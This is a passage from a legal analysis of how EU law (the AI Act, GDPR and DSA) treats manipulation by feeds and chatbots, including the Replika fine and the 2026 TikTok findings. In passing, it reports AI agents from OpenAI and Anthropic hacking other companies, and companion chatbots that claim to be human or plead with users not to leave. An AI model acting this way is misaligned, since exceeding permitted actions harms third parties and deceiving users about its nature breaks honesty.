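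The Commission's two examples of AI companions are extremes. One makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour (paragraph 88). The other is appealing but does not foster unhealthy attachment (paragraph 134). Most real products probably fall between the two. The trials on loneliness do not show where, because they did not establish whether heavy use causes harm. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if the users were children, because the Commission warns about human-like systems that foster unhealthy attachment in them (paragraph 116).

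Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the EU did not design Article 5(1) with relationships between people and chatbots in mind, which may explain why it fits them poorly. The ban depends on a distorted decision that leads to harm, whereas a relationship with a companion chatbot consists of many small decisions, most of them harmless on their own.

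### What counts as subliminal

The Act does not define "subliminal", and its preamble suggests a narrower meaning than the European Commission's guidelines do. Recital 29 refers to sounds and images "beyond human perception". The guidelines include influence that people do not notice or whose workings or effects they are unaware of, and give distraction and a distorted sense of time as examples (paragraph 65). Hardly any feed or chatbot uses imperceptible images, so this part of the ban would barely apply to them under the narrower reading. The broader reading could cover nearly every feed, because few users know how ranking works.

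The guidelines also apply the idea to influence on people's values and opinions. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes this criterion as highly subjective and likely to be difficult to apply.

The problem is less serious than it would have been under the Commission's original proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques. As the Forum explains, the European Parliament pushed for the ban to include manipulative and deceptive techniques, and unintended effects. A regulator who cannot show that a technique is subliminal can now try to show that it is manipulative or deceptive. But the Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative" either, so much of the uncertainty is now about what that term means.

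### Proving what someone would otherwise have done

Nobody can observe the decision a person would have made without the technique. The best substitute is a randomised trial. If people exposed to the technique choose a product more often than the control group, the trial also gives a minimum for the share of those choices that the technique caused:

share caused by the technique ≥ (rate with technique − rate without) / rate with technique

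In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after the sales talk and 26.8% after neutral descriptions, which gives:

(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 ≈ 56%

So at least 56% of the people who chose a sponsored book after the sales talk would not have done so with the neutral chatbot. The true share would be higher if the talk also put some people off. If one of these buyers is chosen at random, the sales talk more likely than not changed their decision.

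The answer depends heavily on the comparison, however. Suppose the company argues that praising a product is ordinary selling and that only the failure to disclose the sponsorship could be deceptive. The right comparison is then a chatbot that gives the same sales talk with labels and a warning. In that version, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book:

(61.2 − 55.5) / 61.2 ≈ 9%

The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, so the true minimum could be zero. A regulator therefore has to define the technique precisely before anyone can say what would have happened without it.

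Small effects are also hard to prove in individual cases. The hidden campaign by Velez and colleagues moved support for a basic income by about one percentage point. If support rose from 50% to 51%, it would be certain only that at least about 2% of supporters held their view because of the campaign. Among a million users, the net gain would be 10,000 supporters, but almost no individual could show that the assistant had changed their mind.

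The European Commission tries to avoid this problem by following consumer law, under which an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision (paragraph 80). For the AI Act, it says a system need only be capable of impairing people's decisions to this degree, judged by the circumstances and the available science (paragraph 84). That is sensible for a preventive law, but a company could object that the words "reasonably likely" in point (a) apply to the harm and not to the changed decision. The objection is weaker if the company meant to distort behaviour, because the Act covers the objective as well as the effect. An internal document setting out such a plan could be more useful to a regulator than any experiment.

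Companies also run the experiments that a regulator would need. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows the Commission's AI Office to order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems, explain them and keep relevant data. With that access, the office could examine A/B tests that compared a manipulative design with a milder one. Such tests usually record clicks, purchases and time spent, so they would be better evidence that a design distorted users' behaviour than that it harmed them.

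### Slow changes and small harms

The Act's wording is easier to apply to a single bad purchase than to a gradual change in preferences. If a feed gradually gets someone interested in conspiracy theories, each later click may be what that person now wants. That makes it hard to identify one decision the feed distorted, and even harder to determine what the person's preferences would have been without it.

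The European Commission's guidelines give some support to a broader view. The Commission says that distortion can affect how people form opinions and beliefs (paragraph 78), and that an informed decision requires people to understand how the system may affect their own behaviour (paragraph 79). Someone who doesn't know that a feed is changing their tastes lacks that understanding, but so do most people who use any recommender. Lack of understanding is therefore a poor way to separate illegal feeds from legal ones, and the distinction would depend almost entirely on the requirement of significant harm.

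Recital 29 states that harm can build up over time. The Commission notes that psychological harm in particular may accumulate unnoticed at first (paragraph 88), and that short-lived effects may count if they occur often (paragraph 92). An AI companion that keeps a teenager up for an extra hour every night could therefore be illegal, even though one late night would not matter. This is a good answer to the criticism that the ban overlooks gradual harm to an individual.

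Small harms to different people do not seem to add up in the way that repeated harms to one person do. If a feed kept ten million people awake for an extra ten minutes on a single night, they would lose about 190 years of sleep in total, but nobody would have suffered significantly. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but requires the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case" (paragraph 91).

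Similarly, a hidden political campaign could change the result of an election without causing physical, psychological or financial harm to the voters it persuaded. The Commission says that broader harm to society may compound these individual harms in some cases (paragraph 86), but it is unclear whether harm to society alone would ever be enough for the ban to apply.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

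Breaking either ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (paragraph 55). National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety, were originally responsible for enforcing the bans against companies, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them (paragraph 53).

The July 2026 amendments moved many of the most important cases to the AI Office. Under Regulation 2026/1744, it is now the only enforcer for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. It would therefore handle cases about a very large platform's feed or a shopping feature that OpenAI built into ChatGPT. A start-up's companion chatbot running on another company's model would normally remain under a national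 authority. For very large platforms, the Digital Services Act's risk assessments are the first step in examining an AI system, but the AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

The AI Office can make a company's promises binding, order changes and impose further daily penalties until the company complies. It has five years to act, and if an infringement is ongoing, the five years start only when the infringement ends. This is useful for harms that take years to appear.

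The bans on manipulation and exploitation do not seem to have produced a prominent case in their first 20 months. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a different matter as the first test of the EU's AI rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. The lack of a well-known manipulation case fits the Future of Privacy Forum's view that the legal threshold is high. It could also reflect how recently some of the regulators took up their roles.

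The amendments left points (a) and (b) unchanged but added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates or alters realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. Regulators do not have to prove that anyone's decision was distorted or that significant harm followed.

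A rule written this way is much easier to enforce because an investigator can test what the system produces. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for specific kinds of steering, for instance by requiring companion chatbots to let users end a conversation when they say goodbye. Such a rule would miss manipulative behaviour that nobody had thought to list, which the broader wording of points (a) and (b) can in principle cover.

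### Disclosure and the risks of general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, AI providers have also had to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, a duty meant partly to reduce deception and manipulation (SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026)). The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists chatbots, voice assistants and companion devices among the systems this covers, and says providers must tell users clearly, no later than their first interaction.

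Some AI companions still claim to be human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several characters in November 2026 whether they were human. Two on Character.ai said yes, one of them in the role of Oscar Wilde, while one on another app said it was "not quite human". It isn't clear whether these conversations took place in the EU or what notices the apps displayed. A user who chats with Oscar Wilde is unlikely to be fooled, but the same answer from a character playing an ordinary friend could be more misleading.

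Disclosure probably does little to prevent steering. People can know they are talking to software without knowing it has a sponsor. The European Commission accepts that disclosure may not always be enough, and that a system with a notice could still break the ban if it meets all the other conditions (footnote to paragraph 72).

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, including those behind chatbots. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI. A developer that follows the code has to consider whether its model could be used to manipulate people on a large scale, even without evidence that it has harmed anyone or changed anyone's mind. The code is therefore better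 suited than Article 5 to the danger of small effects on millions of people. But it applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not cover the specialised ranking models that run most feeds.

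## Profiling and automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, governs what organisations do with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It contains no general ban on manipulation, but it applies indirectly to steering by feeds and chatbots, because a system that adapts to individuals needs data about them. A feed records what someone did, uses that record to predict what they will do next and selects posts accordingly. The GDPR regulates the recording and prediction even if nobody is harmed, and it sometimes restricts the selection too. Unlike under the AI Act's bans, a regulator therefore doesn't have to prove a distorted decision or significant harm.

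### What counts as profiling

Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include predicting someone's health, interests or behaviour. LinkedIn's ranker profiles members when it uses their recent impressions to estimate how likely they are to comment on a post. Showing everyone the same list of the day's most popular videos is not profiling.

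Chatbots are harder to classify. A chatbot that answers a question about train times may be processing personal data, since the question comes from an identifiable account, but it is hardly evaluating the person. If it builds up a description of a user in its memory, such as recently divorced and worried about money, and adjusts its answers to fit, it is profiling that user. Storing a note about a nut allergy falls somewhere between these two cases.

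The GDPR's definition of profiling covers predicting people's preferences and behaviour but does not mention changing them. A feed that moved its users towards more predictable tastes would have more accurate profiles, so the regulation's accuracy requirement would not stop it. Any limit on such a feed has to come from the general rules on using personal data.

### A legal basis for personalisation

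Under Article 6, every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases. A company that runs a commercial feed or chatbot will usually rely on consent, on necessity for a contract with the user, or on its "legitimate interests", which must not be outweighed by the user's interests and rights.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) examined all three in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* in July 2023. Germany's competition authority had barred Facebook from combining what members did on the site with data from other websites and apps unless they consented. Facebook argued that its contract with members required personalisation. The Court ruled that the processing must be objectively indispensable to what the contract promises. Personalised content may be useful to members, but the Court doubted that it was necessary, because Facebook could offer an equivalent service without it. The Court left the final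 assessment to the German court.

Legitimate interests did not justify Facebook's personalised adverts either. The Court held that people cannot reasonably expect a social network to use their data in this way without consent, even if the network is free. Facebook could still rely on consent, but members had to be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the service. The Court added that the company could offer those who refused an equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta introduced a paid version without adverts later that year. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that large platforms would usually not obtain valid consent if they offered only a choice between paying and accepting tracking.

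The judgment is less restrictive for a feed that ranks posts using only what people do on the platform. Users probably expect their likes to affect what they see, which supports a company's reliance on legitimate interests. They are less likely to expect the company to keep a record of every pause for years. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court ruled that a platform may not use all the data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. The ruling was about adverts, but the principle that companies should use no more data than they need also applies to ranking.

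If a chatbot works with its memory off, consent may be a safer legal basis for memory than contract, because it is difficult to call memory indispensable. The contract argument has some support, since a user who switches memory on wants the chatbot to remember things. Using remembered chats to choose adverts is a separate purpose, and the Court's reasoning about Facebook points towards consent for that too.

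### Traits that a system infers

Article 9 generally prohibits processing data that reveals sensitive matters such as health, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The main exception for a commercial service is explicit consent. This rule often applies to chatbots, because people tell them about their illnesses.

Feeds usually have to infer sensitive traits. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation, so the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data also covers data that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

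This matters for the feed that learns to keep a sad user watching by showing sad videos. Nobody intended it to detect depression, and the model may have no label for depression, only numbers representing the user. On a literal reading of the Court's words, neither fact is a defence if those numbers indicate the user's health. But the same reading would mean that nearly every feed processes sensitive data, since what people read hints at how they vote. A company could argue that numbers reveal nothing if nobody can interpret them. The two judgments do not settle this, because both concerned information that a person could read.

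### Fairness and deceptive design

Article 5 requires companies to process personal data fairly, which is the closest the GDPR comes to a rule against manipulation. In its guidance, the EDPB interprets this as ruling out processing that is unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading, and warns companies against exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

The Irish Data Protection Commission applied the GDPR's fairness principle to TikTok in 2023. TikTok had made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default. During registration, a pop-up invited them to go private or press "Skip", and when they posted their first video, another showed "Post Now" in bold beside a paler "Cancel". The EDPB, which settled a dispute between national authorities over the case, concluded that both pop-ups nudged children towards the less private option and were unfair. The Irish authority fined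 TikTok €345 million for these and other breaches. The regulators did not need to establish what TikTok hid or intended, although philosophers' tests for manipulation give different results for a public default depending on those facts.

Like that case, the EDPB's 2023 guidelines on deceptive design in social media concern choices about personal data. They describe six families of dark pattern, including overloading people with requests, obstructing them and stirring their emotions. In one example of emotional steering, a platform teases users for being a "lone wolf" to get them to share their location. A companion chatbot that pleads with someone not to log off uses a similar technique, but to prolong the conversation. Fairness under the GDPR applies more clearly when the chatbot also seeks their data or uses personal data about them to make its plea.

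The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also bans deceptive interfaces, but its ban excludes practices that the GDPR or consumer law already covers. In draft guidelines published in September 2025, the EDPB tries to mark the boundary. Roughly, a design falls under the GDPR if it influences people through, or in relation to, the processing of their personal data. The EDPB also says in the draft that while someone is using the feed without profiling that the DSA requires very large platforms to offer, the platform should not keep profiling them in the background to prepare later recommendations.

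### The right to object

Article 21 allows people to object to profiling that a company bases on its legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the company relies on consent instead, the person can withdraw that consent.

The right to object to direct marketing is absolute. Once a person objects, the company must stop using their data for it, including for related profiling, and cannot argue that its own interests are more important. In March 2025 Meta settled a case over the equivalent right in UK law by agreeing to stop using the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll's data to target adverts at her. The right would also cover adverts that a chatbot company chooses using a person's past conversations.

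The right to object to profiling for direct marketing probably does not cover most of a feed. A friend's holiday photo is not marketing, even if the platform ranked it to keep the user looking at adverts. So a user can make the platform stop profiling them for adverts, but the platform may still try to justify profiling them to rank other posts.

### When software decides alone

Article 22 restricts both what a company may decide about someone and what data it may use. The article, reproduced on GDPR.eu as *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

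**Decision.** The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a consumer credit because of a SCHUFA score, an automated estimate of how likely someone is to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the consumer's legal protection, because the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency, which does, could say that it had decided nothing.

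Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a company can't avoid it just by having someone click "approve". *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

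The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of automated decisions that significantly affect a person: refusing an online credit application and rejecting a job applicant without any human involvement. The stakes need not be very large, though. In the case behind the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority.

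That case was about what the company had to tell the customer afterwards. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable people to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula is not enough, but telling someone how different data would have changed the result may be.

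Suppose this applied to the invented feed with three posts, in which a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5. A user asks why a political provocation came first. The model had predicted a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, giving a score of 0.35, while the explainer on tax came second with 0.27. The provocation would have lost first place if the predicted chance of a reply had been below:

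(0.27 − 0.05) / 5 = 4.4%

A useful answer would be that the user often replies to such posts, and that the explainer would have come first if they had replied somewhat less. A real ranker has far more inputs, but its operator can run the same kind of test by changing the user's history and scoring the posts again. If the company considers the details a trade secret, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the user may see, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

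### Is ranking a feed such a decision?

The SCHUFA judgment makes it easier to argue that ranking a feed is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (National Law Review, 2023), the judgment requires only that a score rules someone out in practice. A feed's scores determine the order of posts more directly than a credit score determines whether someone gets a loan, because a lender still has to act on the credit score. Users can scroll down to a low-scoring post, but few will. The ranking is also fully automated, so the main dispute is over how significant its effect is.

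Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 and the EDPB later endorsed, the significance of a decision depends on whether it could considerably affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect on them or exclude them from something. Targeted advertising usually doesn't have a significant effect. The guidelines' example is a fashion advert aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. But it can, depending on how intrusive the tracking is, what people expect, how the advert reaches them and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities. For instance, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans may take one and fall further into debt.

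That reasoning applies fairly well to feeds. A feed that shows a depressed teenager thousands of videos about suicide acts on a vulnerability over a long period, and may affect far more than what he watches. The effect on him can be serious even if the company does not know his diagnosis.

The first argument against is that putting one post above another rarely matters to anybody. LinkedIn's system typically scores 512 posts every time a member opens the app, and the field experiments on feeds found small or uncertain average effects on feelings and opinions. The remedies also suit feeds poorly. Where an exception allows automated decisions, companies must provide safeguards, which may include human intervention, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, but no platform could employ enough people to review the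 order of every feed.

One answer to the second objection is to treat a pattern of selection, rather than each ranking, as the decision. An employee can't check 512 posts, but could look at why an account has received mostly videos about self-harm for a month and reset it. This would stretch the word "decision", though perhaps no further than the court did in SCHUFA.

Ranking a feed also involves decisions about the people whose posts are ranked, and the case for applying Article 22 is stronger for them than for readers. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had made an automated decision under Article 22 when its software restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account, which he used for his work. Losing an audience can cost someone income, unlike seeing a slightly different set of posts.

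For most users, an ordinary feed probably falls outside Article 22, but one that persistently acts on a particular person's vulnerability could fall within it. In its 2025 draft guidelines, the EDPB likewise accepts that recommendations may sometimes be decisions under Article 22. A chatbot's reply is usually less likely to be covered, because the user can ignore its advice, but a chatbot that used a profile to refuse someone a service or offer them a worse price would be closer to the credit cases. If Article 22 did apply to a feed, the platform would probably need explicit consent, since the Court has doubted that personalisation is necessary for the contract.

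### Replika

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has used the GDPR against a companion chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was concerned about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka said it excluded minors, but the app had no real age check, and some of its replies were unsuitable for children.

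In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that at the time of the order Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and had no way of verifying age. It considered the age checks Luka had since introduced deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

The Garante could establish these breaches without proving manipulation. It did not have to decide whether Replika's displays of affection were deceptive or whether its users had become dependent, and research has not settled either question. That allowed it to act quickly, while the AI Act's ban on manipulation has yet to produce a prominent case. But a company could fix all these faults and still offer a companion that makes people feel guilty for leaving, although age checks would keep most children away from it.

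### Steering that the GDPR misses

A system can steer people without profiling them. In the UK political trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added very little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. The opinionated writing assistant tested by Jakesch and colleagues steered writers without any information about them. The GDPR still applies to what people type into such systems if it is linked to them, but removing the profile would leave most of the influence. Feeds depend more on profiles, so the GDPR constrains them more.

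Consent offers weak protection when the company designs the request. In a small 2020 experiment with cookie pop-ups, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Consent obtained this way may well be invalid, and the French data protection authority fined Google and Facebook in 2022 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. But regulators have to act against each interface separately. A companion chatbot that someone regards as a friend may also be able to obtain their consent without a dark pattern.

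Individual rights also do little about effects on groups. Someone who objects to profiling still lives among people whose feeds are profiled, and reads what politicians and journalists write for those feeds. A platform can still use a model trained on other people's data to infer much about them from a few clicks, if it is allowed to use those clicks. And when a hidden campaign has a small effect on many users, it is difficult for any one of them to claim compensation, because they face the same problem of proof as under the AI Act.

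### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. These changes are still only proposals and are separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its own position in February and must then negotiate with the member states (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

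The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information which could identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. That could have taken some profiles out of the GDPR. Member states have rejected the change, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They do want to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object, which would make it easier for chatbot developers to justify training on users' conversations. The Council presidency's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), also lists a new exception for sensitive data in AI development, restricted to "incidental and residual processing".

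The Commission also wanted to loosen Article 22. Turki explains that, at present, an equally effective human alternative can weaken a company's claim that automation was necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, that alternative would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute think this would have strengthened Uber's position against the drivers. The effect on feeds would probably be smaller, because the realistic alternative to a personalised feed is an unpersonalised one, not a human editor for each user.

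Member states seem to have dropped this change too. The campaign group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that it was missing from an early compromise text, and the presidency's June list of GDPR amendments contained nothing on Article 22. Parliament could still restore the change. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*.

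A less noticed proposal could narrow the right to obtain a copy of one's data. Turki reports that companies could gain broader grounds to refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for a dispute with an employer. Uber drivers used such requests to learn how the company's software affected their work. Users who want to know what a feed has inferred about them would still have a data protection purpose, but those who want to donate their data to researchers might find it harder to obtain.

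## Recommender duties under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Unlike the GDPR and the AI Act's bans, it mentions recommender systems by name. The largest services must identify and reduce the risks their systems create. A company that does this badly breaks the law even if nobody can show that its feed distorted a particular decision.

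The table lists the main duties roughly from weakest to strongest, following the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*.

| Article | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main ranking criteria and make any choice of feed easy to reach |
| 25 | Online platforms | Avoid interfaces that deceive or manipulate users |
| 28 | Online platforms open to minors | Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors |
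| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them |

A service counts as very large once it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission has designated it.

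### Explanations, interfaces and children

Under Article 27, a platform's terms and conditions must set out the criteria that matter most in deciding what users see, and the reasons for their relative importance. The company running the invented three-post feed would have to disclose that it predicts likes and replies, and why replies count for more. It is less clear whether it would have to disclose that a reply weighs five times as much as a like, although that ratio put the political provocation first. X's public description of its feed leaves out the size of the weights.

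Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This resembles the AI Act's ban on manipulation but does not require significant harm. However, the second paragraph excludes practices covered by the GDPR or by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which together cover many of the dark patterns that people complain about. Article 25 lists subscriptions that are harder to end than to start as a subject for future guidelines, although consumer law may already cover many of them.

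The European Commission has still applied the ban. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the blue checkmark that X sold to users misled people about whether the company had verified an account. Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their procedures for reporting illegal content.

Article 28 bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Its broader duty to keep minors safe is vague, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. They suggest measures such as making accounts private and turning autoplay off by default, and basing recommendations more on what children say they want than on what they watch. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission relies on them when it judges whether a platform has complied with the duty.

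### A feed without profiling

The option that Article 38 requires could be a list of the newest posts from accounts the user follows, or of the most popular videos in the country. It does not have to be the default, so its effect depends on whether people can find it and whether the platform remembers their choice.

Facebook and Instagram offered a feed not based on profiling, but switched users back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to make the non-profiled option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it. The court held that a choice that does not last conflicts with the DSA's aim of giving users control, and that Meta's design was a prohibited dark pattern. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5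 million, if Meta did not comply. The ruling was made in summary proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal.

The case shows that private groups can enforce parts of the DSA in national courts without waiting for the Commission. They can also complain to regulators, as EDRi (2026) did about YouTube in March, citing Article 38 and the rule in Article 27 that a choice of feed must be directly accessible. Amazon challenged the duty itself in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), asking the EU's General Court to annul its designation or at least free it from having to offer recommendations without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

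Article 38 lets users opt out of personalised ranking but does nothing for those who keep it. Turning off profiling also does not necessarily produce a better feed. In the Meta trial during the 2020 US election, the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked one.

### Assessing and reducing systemic risks

Articles 34 and 35 apply to the default feed too. A very large service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, serious consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing, and "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The service must consider how its recommender's design influences each risk.

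The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. These can include testing and changing the recommender. The DSA's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 88*, adds that companies may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations". That gives the Commission a basis for objecting to the signals a feed uses as well as the posts it shows.

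These duties are better suited than the AI Act's bans to small effects on many people. If a feed made millions of users each lose a few minutes of sleep, that could count as a foreseeable effect on public health. But the DSA sets no threshold for how large a risk has to be, or how far a company must reduce it. The company is also the first to assess its own product. Independent auditors check its compliance every year at the company's expense, and the Commission can order it to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms.

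### The TikTok findings of 2026

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings in that case, two of which directly concern how the app holds people's attention.

The Commission's preliminary findings set out what it suspects and why, but they do not establish that TikTok broke the law. As IT-Online explains, TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators also gives its opinion. The Commission may adopt a decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover only after these steps. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission used that figure, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

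The first findings, in February 2026, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission argues that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts them into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. It faults TikTok for disregarding signs of such use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These data, which TikTok holds, do not prove harm, but they are an obvious place to look for compulsive use.

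The Commission also thought TikTok's remedies were weak because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls took time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, adapt the recommender, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them.

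The second findings, in July, were mainly about who could see children's videos. TikTok let minors make their accounts public, which could expose their videos to people without a TikTok account, and it could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) says that even on a public account, a minor's videos should by default be visible only to users the minor has accepted, and that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users. The Irish fine of 2023 concerned accounts that were public by default. The new findings go further because they limit what can happen after a teenager has chosen to make an account public.

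The European Commission's third findings, published on 6 November, concerned the core of TikTok's product, its "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of a type of content when someone shows interest in it. This can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Part of the problem is that someone who keeps watching a weight-loss video because it upsets them may send the feed the same signal as someone who enjoys it.

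Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*) that they had deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as the "what I eat in a day" trend. Such videos may be harmless individually but harmful when hundreds are shown in a row. The investigators obtained internal documents from TikTok and studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health specialists and system designers. They said they had not needed the exact algorithm. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge.

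The Commission considers TikTok's existing remedies ineffective because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues had found a similar problem in tests with automated accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the Commission's press release at length, the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose recommendations and rely more on preferences users state explicitly.

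Ranking by users' explicit preferences instead of their viewing behaviour would be a major change for a video app, since people watch far more videos than they like or comment on. It would probably help users who are drawn to videos they wish they had not seen. It would help less if someone with an eating disorder asked for more weight-loss videos, so explicit preferences cannot replace other safeguards.

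TikTok rejected these findings too. A spokesperson said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented the platform's architecture and commitment to safety, and that TikTok gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The reply, which Dittmer (2026) quotes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, does not identify the supposed errors.

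### What TikTok measured

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk assessment that TikTok published for 2025. In that assessment, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. TikTok calls this "Concentrated Content". The dispute is therefore mostly about whether TikTok examined the risk properly and whether its remedies work.

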